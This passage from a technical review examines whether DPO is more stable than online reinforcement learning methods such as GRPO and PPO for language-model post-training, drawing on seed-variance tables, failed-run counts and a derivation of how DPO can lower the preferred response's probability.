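A newer result favours a model's own responses. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM 9B on pairs from a different, 3-billion-parameter model. EuroLLM gained at most 1.7 points and often stayed the same or got slightly worse, whereas training on its own pairs had improved it in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* concludes that what matters is which model wrote the responses, rather than their quality. But the other model was only a third as large, so its responses may have been worse.

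### Noise and instability in these runs

All these studies mainly report rewards, accuracies and win rates. A better score for online training could mean that its gradients were less noisy, pointed in a better direction on average, or were noisier but pointed in a much better direction. The replayed run of Tang and colleagues kept all the randomness of the sampled responses and still matched online training, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. Any harm from sampling noise was smaller than the benefit of fresh responses.

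Lanchantin and colleagues ran two tests that come closer to measuring the effect of noise. In one, they paired every correct response to a maths problem with every incorrect one and averaged the DPO loss over all the pairs. With four of each, averaging over the 16 pairs would halve the standard deviation that comes from the choice of responses to that problem, at least at the start of training. Using all the pairs made no substantial difference to the reward. In the other test, they varied the number of responses per prompt in GRPO. Accuracy on Math500 was 55.7 per cent with 4 responses, 58.1 with 8 and 57.6 with 12. Extra responses seem to have helped up to a point, after which noise from this source no longer limited accuracy.

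Some runs went wrong, both online and with older responses. The chat runs became unstable when the responses were up to 100 updates old, and using fresher ones fixed this. On maths, online DPO failed when the reference model stayed fixed. Early in training, the policy's short responses were correct more often than its long ones, and its responses then kept getting shorter until its reward fell. Updating the reference model prevented this.

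Lanchantin and colleagues addressed sudden divergence in DPO by using a larger Adam epsilon. This also slows learning, but they could offset that with a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping. The maths runs used an epsilon of $10^{-4}$, ten thousand times the value in the chat runs, which relied on tighter clipping instead. Neither remedy changes where the responses come from.

Some evidence points the other way. In the task where Tajwar and colleagues found no benefit from fresher responses, the runs with the freshest responses were sometimes unstable, as one would expect if sampling added noise without any benefit. But they tested REINFORCE and a form of weighted imitation on that task, not DPO, which might have behaved differently.

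Training on fixed data was still sensitive to small changes. When Tang and colleagues first tried to replay an online run, the learning curves diverged drastically if one or two batches were missing or if the same text was split into tokens differently. They don't report win rates for those failed replays, so the final policies may still have been equally good.

The error bars on the maths results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs, because Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one trained model per method. They generated 50 solutions to each problem and reported a standard error of 1.1 to 1.6 points on Math500. With 500 problems, the standard deviation from sampling solutions is at most about 2.2 points for a single pass through the test and about 0.3 points for the average of 50 passes. The reported errors therefore probably describe a single pass, which would make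 the averages more precise than the error bars indicate. The four best methods on Math500 are within 1.7 points of each other, and a second training run of any of them might have changed their order.

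## Whether DPO is more stable from run to run

People who call DPO stable may mean that repeated runs give similar results, that few runs collapse, or that it needs little tuning. There is little evidence on the first, because most comparisons of DPO with an online method train only one model per method. Two papers from 2026 train with both DPO and a form of GRPO on several seeds, but neither includes PPO, RLOO or ordinary chat training.

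### Repeated runs

Even when the model generates nothing, a new seed changes the order of the training data. It also changes the starting values in LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. In GRPO, the seed also affects which responses the policy samples.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied all of these. They took multiple-choice survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans had different majority answers, and built eleven training sets whose share of Democratic answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they trained three models with DPO, GRPO or both. The outcome was the share of a model's partisan answers that matched the Democratic majority, on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated every stage with three seeds. The table gives the standard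 deviation between seeds, pooled over the eleven training sets:

| Training after SFT | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

GRPO's results varied nearly three times as much as DPO's on Qwen3 and over five times as much on OLMo 2, but the two varied about equally on Llama. This comparison is the most direct support for the claim that DPO varies less from run to run. Liu and colleagues suggest sampling as one possible reason for GRPO's larger spread.

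The lack of sampling can't fully explain DPO's smaller variation. SFT doesn't sample from the model either, and its results varied more than DPO's on all three models, even though the DPO runs began with an SFT stage. DPO also made the models very confident in their answers, so small differences in the weights were less likely to change an answer. When DPO came after GRPO, the spread was the largest on two models, so a final stage without sampling didn't reliably remove differences that had arisen earlier. The task is also unusual because each answer is a single option number rather than a long text.

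Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that DPO was no more stable from run to run than a version of GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and three seeds per method, the GRPO version solved 58.0 per cent of the problems, with a standard deviation between seeds of 0.57 points, and DPO solved 49.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. In a second experiment with the same size of model and five seeds, DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points.

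Those two figures for DPO don't necessarily conflict, because three runs give a very poor estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an estimate of 0.6 from three runs is compatible with a true value between about 0.3 and 3.8. Li takes a standard deviation of 2.01 points for DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model as a sign of instability at that scale, but it comes from only two runs, which scored about 2.8 points apart. Models of that size also often gave answers in the wrong format, so the difference may reflect formatting more than maths.

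Li also found that the first offline repeats were all the same run, because a fault in the training software made it ignore the seed when shuffling the data. This is probably why several standard deviations in the published results are still exactly 0.0. A reader who doesn't know about the fault might conclude that DPO is perfectly repeatable.

Other papers repeat one kind of training without the other. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, used Noise-Contrastive Alignment (NCA), which trains on fixed pairs as DPO does but has a different loss. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *QLPO* (2026) propose changes to GRPO and report repeated runs of ordinary GRPO for comparison. In the table, Li's results are for GSM8K alone and the others are averages over several benchmarks:

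| Source | Training | Model size (billions of parameters) | Seeds | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first experiment | DPO | 1.5 | 3 | 0.61 |
| Li, second experiment | DPO | 1.5 | 5 | 2.27 |
| Wu and colleagues | NCA, fixed pairs | 1.5 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Li, first experiment | GRPO variant | 1.5 | 3 | 0.57 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | GRPO | 1.5 and 7 | 3 | 0.46 and 0.44 |
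| *QLPO* | GRPO | 3 and 7 | 3 | 0.7 and 0.5 |

The models, data and tests differ, so we can't use the table to rank the methods. But the GRPO rows don't show a larger spread than the others, as they should if sampling made runs much less repeatable. GRPO may look more repeatable here than it would be for a beginner, because researchers who publish repeated runs of it have usually found settings that work.

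Repeatability also depends on the measure. In *QLPO*, GRPO's accuracy varied by less than a point, but its average response length varied by about 12 per cent. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports three GRPO runs on AIME competition problems. In these runs, a single attempt was correct 8.4, 7.6 and 8.7 per cent of the time, while the estimated chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts was 43.3, 47.8 and 44.4 per cent.

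An overall score can hide differences between offline runs in the same way. *CaveBench* (2026) tests reasoning about sequences of physical events. Two runs with KTO, an offline method that learns from labels on single responses, scored 47.8 and 50.3 per cent overall, but 35.0 and 41.5 per cent on questions with four events. Two runs with SimPO, a method related to DPO that uses no reference model, both scored 57.2 per cent overall.

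DPO can be repeatable. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to explain its own internal states in words. Over five seeds, the score for getting the gist right rose by an average of 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. Training without sampling isn't always so consistent. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated SFT, changing only the LoRA starting values and the data order. The variation between runs was about twice the error bar that papers usually quote, which leaves out differences between training runs.

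### Runs that fail

A small spread among finished runs does not show that a method is stable if some of its runs collapse. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examined 74 logged runs of PPO and a reward-free variant of it on maths problems. Runs that took several optimiser steps on each batch of responses tended to collapse or diverge. With one step per batch, 8 of 45 runs failed, all with the reward-free variant, and all seven standard PPO runs were stable.

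Both groups sampled from the policy, so sampling alone doesn't explain why runs with several steps per batch failed more often. Taking more steps on a batch makes its responses older, which makes training more offline. But the runs also differed in their starting models, response lengths and clipping limits, and the count leaves out every run that stopped before step 60, including all three runs with 16 steps per batch.

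GRPO can collapse quickly. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), the average reward of a GRPO run with a sampling temperature of 1.2 reached 0.697 but later fell from 0.567 to 0.199 between steps 21 and 23. Another method remained stable with the same model, data and temperature, even though it also sampled from the policy.

Li's results show that the choice of online loss can make a large difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31.2 per cent of the school maths problems before training. After training with three variants of GRPO, it solved 58.0, 39.6 and 5.2 per cent, the last two after a single pass through the data. The five offline methods, including SFT, all improved on the starting score, ending between 38.7 and 54.4 per cent. A developer who picks a method without testing it may therefore run a higher risk with online training, even if a well-chosen online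 method gives the best result.

DPO can also fail suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw it diverge before they raised Adam's epsilon. Wu and colleagues found frequent spikes in the size of the gradient during NCA training on a fixed dataset. They traced many of these spikes to pairs for which the loss was sharply curved, so a small change in the weights changed the gradient a lot. The gradient spiked in 21 per cent of steps that included a pair from the most sharply curved quarter, compared with 5 per cent for the pairs that their own method kept.

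That method regularly rescores the pairs and trains on those with a strong error signal and low curvature. If $p$ is the model's confidence in the right order of a pair, the basic score is roughly

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)}=\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is 1 when the model is undecided and 9 when it gives the right order a probability of only 10 per cent. Training became much smoother, and average accuracy over five seeds rose from 36.1 to 37.3 per cent. Yet the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 points with and without the method. Smoother gradients improved the result without making runs agree more closely, which is a good reason not to judge repeatability from a training curve.

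### Tuning and comparisons of whole methods

When PPO does badly, the cause may be its implementation. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* by adding three techniques to PPO one after another: rescaling the advantages, using larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy.

Their clearest results are on programming problems, with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. After SFT, the model solved 38.6 per cent of introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with batches of 64 reduced this to 18.0 per cent. Rescaling the advantages brought it back to 38.1, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and the moving reference model raised it to 44.4. On a dialogue task, the same three changes raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718.

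Larger batches average out sampling noise, so these results suggest that noise limits PPO on hard problems where a program either passes every test or earns nothing. This fits the earlier calculation, in which rare success makes the signal weak relative to the noise. But rescaled advantages also change the size of the updates, and the moving reference model loosens the penalty for drifting. PPO also fluctuated more with a higher learning rate in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), although it became accurate sooner.

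With all three techniques, PPO beat DPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's dialogue responses in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. On CodeContests, a set of harder programming problems, the model solved 15.2 per cent after SFT, 22.4 per cent after PPO and none after DPO. Many of the programs it wrote after DPO were meaningless.

A score of exactly zero suggests a failed run rather than a fair measure of DPO. Tülu 3's tests showed that DPO's results can depend heavily on its settings. PPO also had two advantages on CodeContests unrelated to stability. It was trained on new programs that its own model generated, each scored with test cases, while DPO was trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The two methods therefore differed in the source of the responses and the feedback as well as the loss, and Xu and colleagues don't report how much the results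 varied across seeds.

Ivison and colleagues separated more of these factors in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Better preference data made the largest difference, raising scores by up to 8 points on instruction following and truthfulness. Replacing DPO with PPO added up to 2.5 points in maths and 1.2 in general domains. A larger reward model added up to 5 points in maths but little elsewhere. Switching to PPO introduced both new responses and a separate reward model, so its gain doesn't measure the effect of sampling alone.

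A gain of 1.2 points is also hard to distinguish from chance with one run per method. If each method's score has a standard deviation of 0.6 points between seeds, as in the NCA experiment, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.85 points. Two runs of the same method would then differ by at least 1.2 points about one time in six.

In *BiasGRPO*, a more recent comparison focused on variance, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to produce less socially biased text. They argue that rewards for this task vary a lot because there is no single right answer, and that PPO's value function predicts them poorly. On a benchmark where lower scores mean less toxic text, the model scored 0.0293 before training, 0.0268 after PPO, 0.0222 after DPO and 0.0140 after GRPO.

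They call GRPO more stable because the standard deviation of its rewards during training averaged 0.067, compared with 0.143 for PPO. This measures the spread of rewards, not gradient noise or differences between runs. The spread could be low because the policy has learned to answer safely, or because its responses have become similar. If the GRPO figure covers only responses to the same prompt, it also excludes differences between prompts.

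The final scores are also hard to attribute to sampling. The DPO runs used the IPO loss and trained mostly on responses written by large commercial models, while PPO and GRPO used a separate reward model. All the methods started with the same learning rate, which may suit one better than another. The significance tests compare answers to the same test prompts, so despite their tiny $p$-values, they don't test whether a second training run would give the same ranking.

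Reddy and colleagues also tried online DPO, which scored 0.0290, almost the same as the untrained model and worse than offline DPO. GRPO did poorly with two responses per prompt, at 0.0243, and better with four or eight. Reddy and colleagues conclude that comparing several responses matters more than training online. This is plausible, but the offline pairs probably contained better text than Phi-2 usually produces, which could also explain why offline DPO beat the online version.

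### How the preferred response can become less likely

Some of DPO's failures can occur even if every run gives similar results. The loss falls as the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses grows. That gap can grow while both responses become less likely, as long as the log-probability of the dispreferred one falls faster.

A single step is enough to see how. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\omega$ the weight on the pair. For a small step of plain gradient descent,

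$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx\eta\beta\omega\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx\eta\beta\omega\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

The gap always grows, by $\eta\beta\omega\|g_w-g_l\|^2$. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$. Suppose the squared lengths of $g_w$ and $g_l$ are 1 and 4, and their dot product is 1.5. Then the preferred response's log-probability falls by 0.5 and the rejected response's by 2.5, in units of $\eta\beta\omega$.

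DPO can make the preferred response less likely when it shares much of its text with the dispreferred one, because their gradients then point in similar directions. An unlikely response also tends to have a larger gradient, since its tokens' probabilities have more room to rise. As training makes the dispreferred response less likely, its gradient may therefore grow and lower the preferred response's probability further.

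The loss also keeps pushing after the dispreferred response has become rare. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, and the policy now gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss on one pair is

$$\log\Big(1+\big(b/a\big)^\beta\Big).$$

For any fixed $a$ above zero, the loss approaches zero as $b$ approaches zero. At $a=0.5$ and $b=0.01$, a tiny reduction in $b$ lowers the loss 50 times as much as an equal increase in $a$. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight on the pair falls to 1 per cent only after the odds of the preferred response have risen by a factor of about $10^{20}$. Opposing labels on similar pairs would stop this rise earlier, but a dataset may have only one label per pair.

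When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses gain it, possibly including one that no pair contains, like C in the earlier example. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also scored such responses wrongly, but the drift penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

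These failures are mainly systematic errors. They come from the loss, the data and the weights that responses share, so a different seed will often give the same result, and larger batches don't remove them. The loss doesn't specify which unseen response gains probability, so that may well vary from run to run. Part of the error is also estimator variance, because the policy might not have moved towards that response if another draw of the dataset had included it. A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always harmful, since a better response may have gained what it lost.

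### Which remedies work

Better-matched data helps, at least for safety. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on pairs with labels for both helpfulness and safety. The base model had learned from the Alpaca dataset, whose responses differ from those in the pairs. Helpfulness in the table is relative to another safety-trained model:

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
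| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after further SFT on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses are unsafe | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without pairs in which both are safe | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on newly generated pairs | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Further SFT made the starting model more like the data, and this alone raised the share of safe responses by 16.4 points. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses improved both safety and helpfulness. Removing pairs with two safe responses made the model safer but much less helpful, because the model had learned helpfulness from those pairs. New pairs fixed safety almost completely but did not fix helpfulness. On the easier set of programming problems, all three sizes of Code Llama scored lower after DPO with newly generated pairs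 than they had after SFT.

Changing the loss can address particular failures. IPO stops rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and rejected responses once the gap reaches a target, but its loss still depends only on the gap, so the probabilities of both responses can fall. Song and colleagues' drift penalty limits how far the policy can move towards unseen responses, but it requires sampling during training. Another remedy is to add a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response. Lanchantin and colleagues found that such a term could favour short responses when they averaged it over the length of the response.

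Li compared DPO with 19 alternative losses on school maths, using five seeds for each. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. ORPO, which combines imitation with a preference loss, came closest, scoring 53.9 per cent against DPO's 49.8. Its scores also varied much less between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.60 points against DPO's 2.27. But DPO's scores varied so much that ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points for the difference to be significant. The experiment therefore can't rule out that some of the alternatives are better, and it covers only one task and one size of model.

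### What open recipes use DPO for

Several open recipes use DPO before reinforcement learning rather than in place of it. Tülu 3 uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Olmo 3, released in 2025, follows the same order. Wu and colleagues describe this sequence as typical of reasoning models, with online training as an optional last stage. They regard the two kinds of preference training as complementary.

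Tülu 3's developers said they used DPO while developing their preference data because it was simple and fast. For Olmo 3, the main reason was quality. Training the model further to imitate a strong model's responses no longer helped, but training it on the contrast between those responses and a weak model's did. The DPO model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the SFT model. The developers of SmolLM3, another open model from 2025, did cite stability, but as a reason for choosing a variant called anchored preference optimization, whose objective they considered more stable than DPO's. Both losses use fixed pairs, so avoiding sampling doesn't explain that choice.

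Using DPO first may still affect how much later reinforcement learning varies between runs. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, adding DPO before GRPO roughly halved the spread between seeds on Qwen3 and OLMo 2 but increased it on Llama. The reduction might not be a benefit, because a model that DPO has made very confident gives GRPO less varied answers to compare. If nearly all the sampled answers are the same, their rewards hardly differ, and the runs may agree because GRPO is changing the model less.
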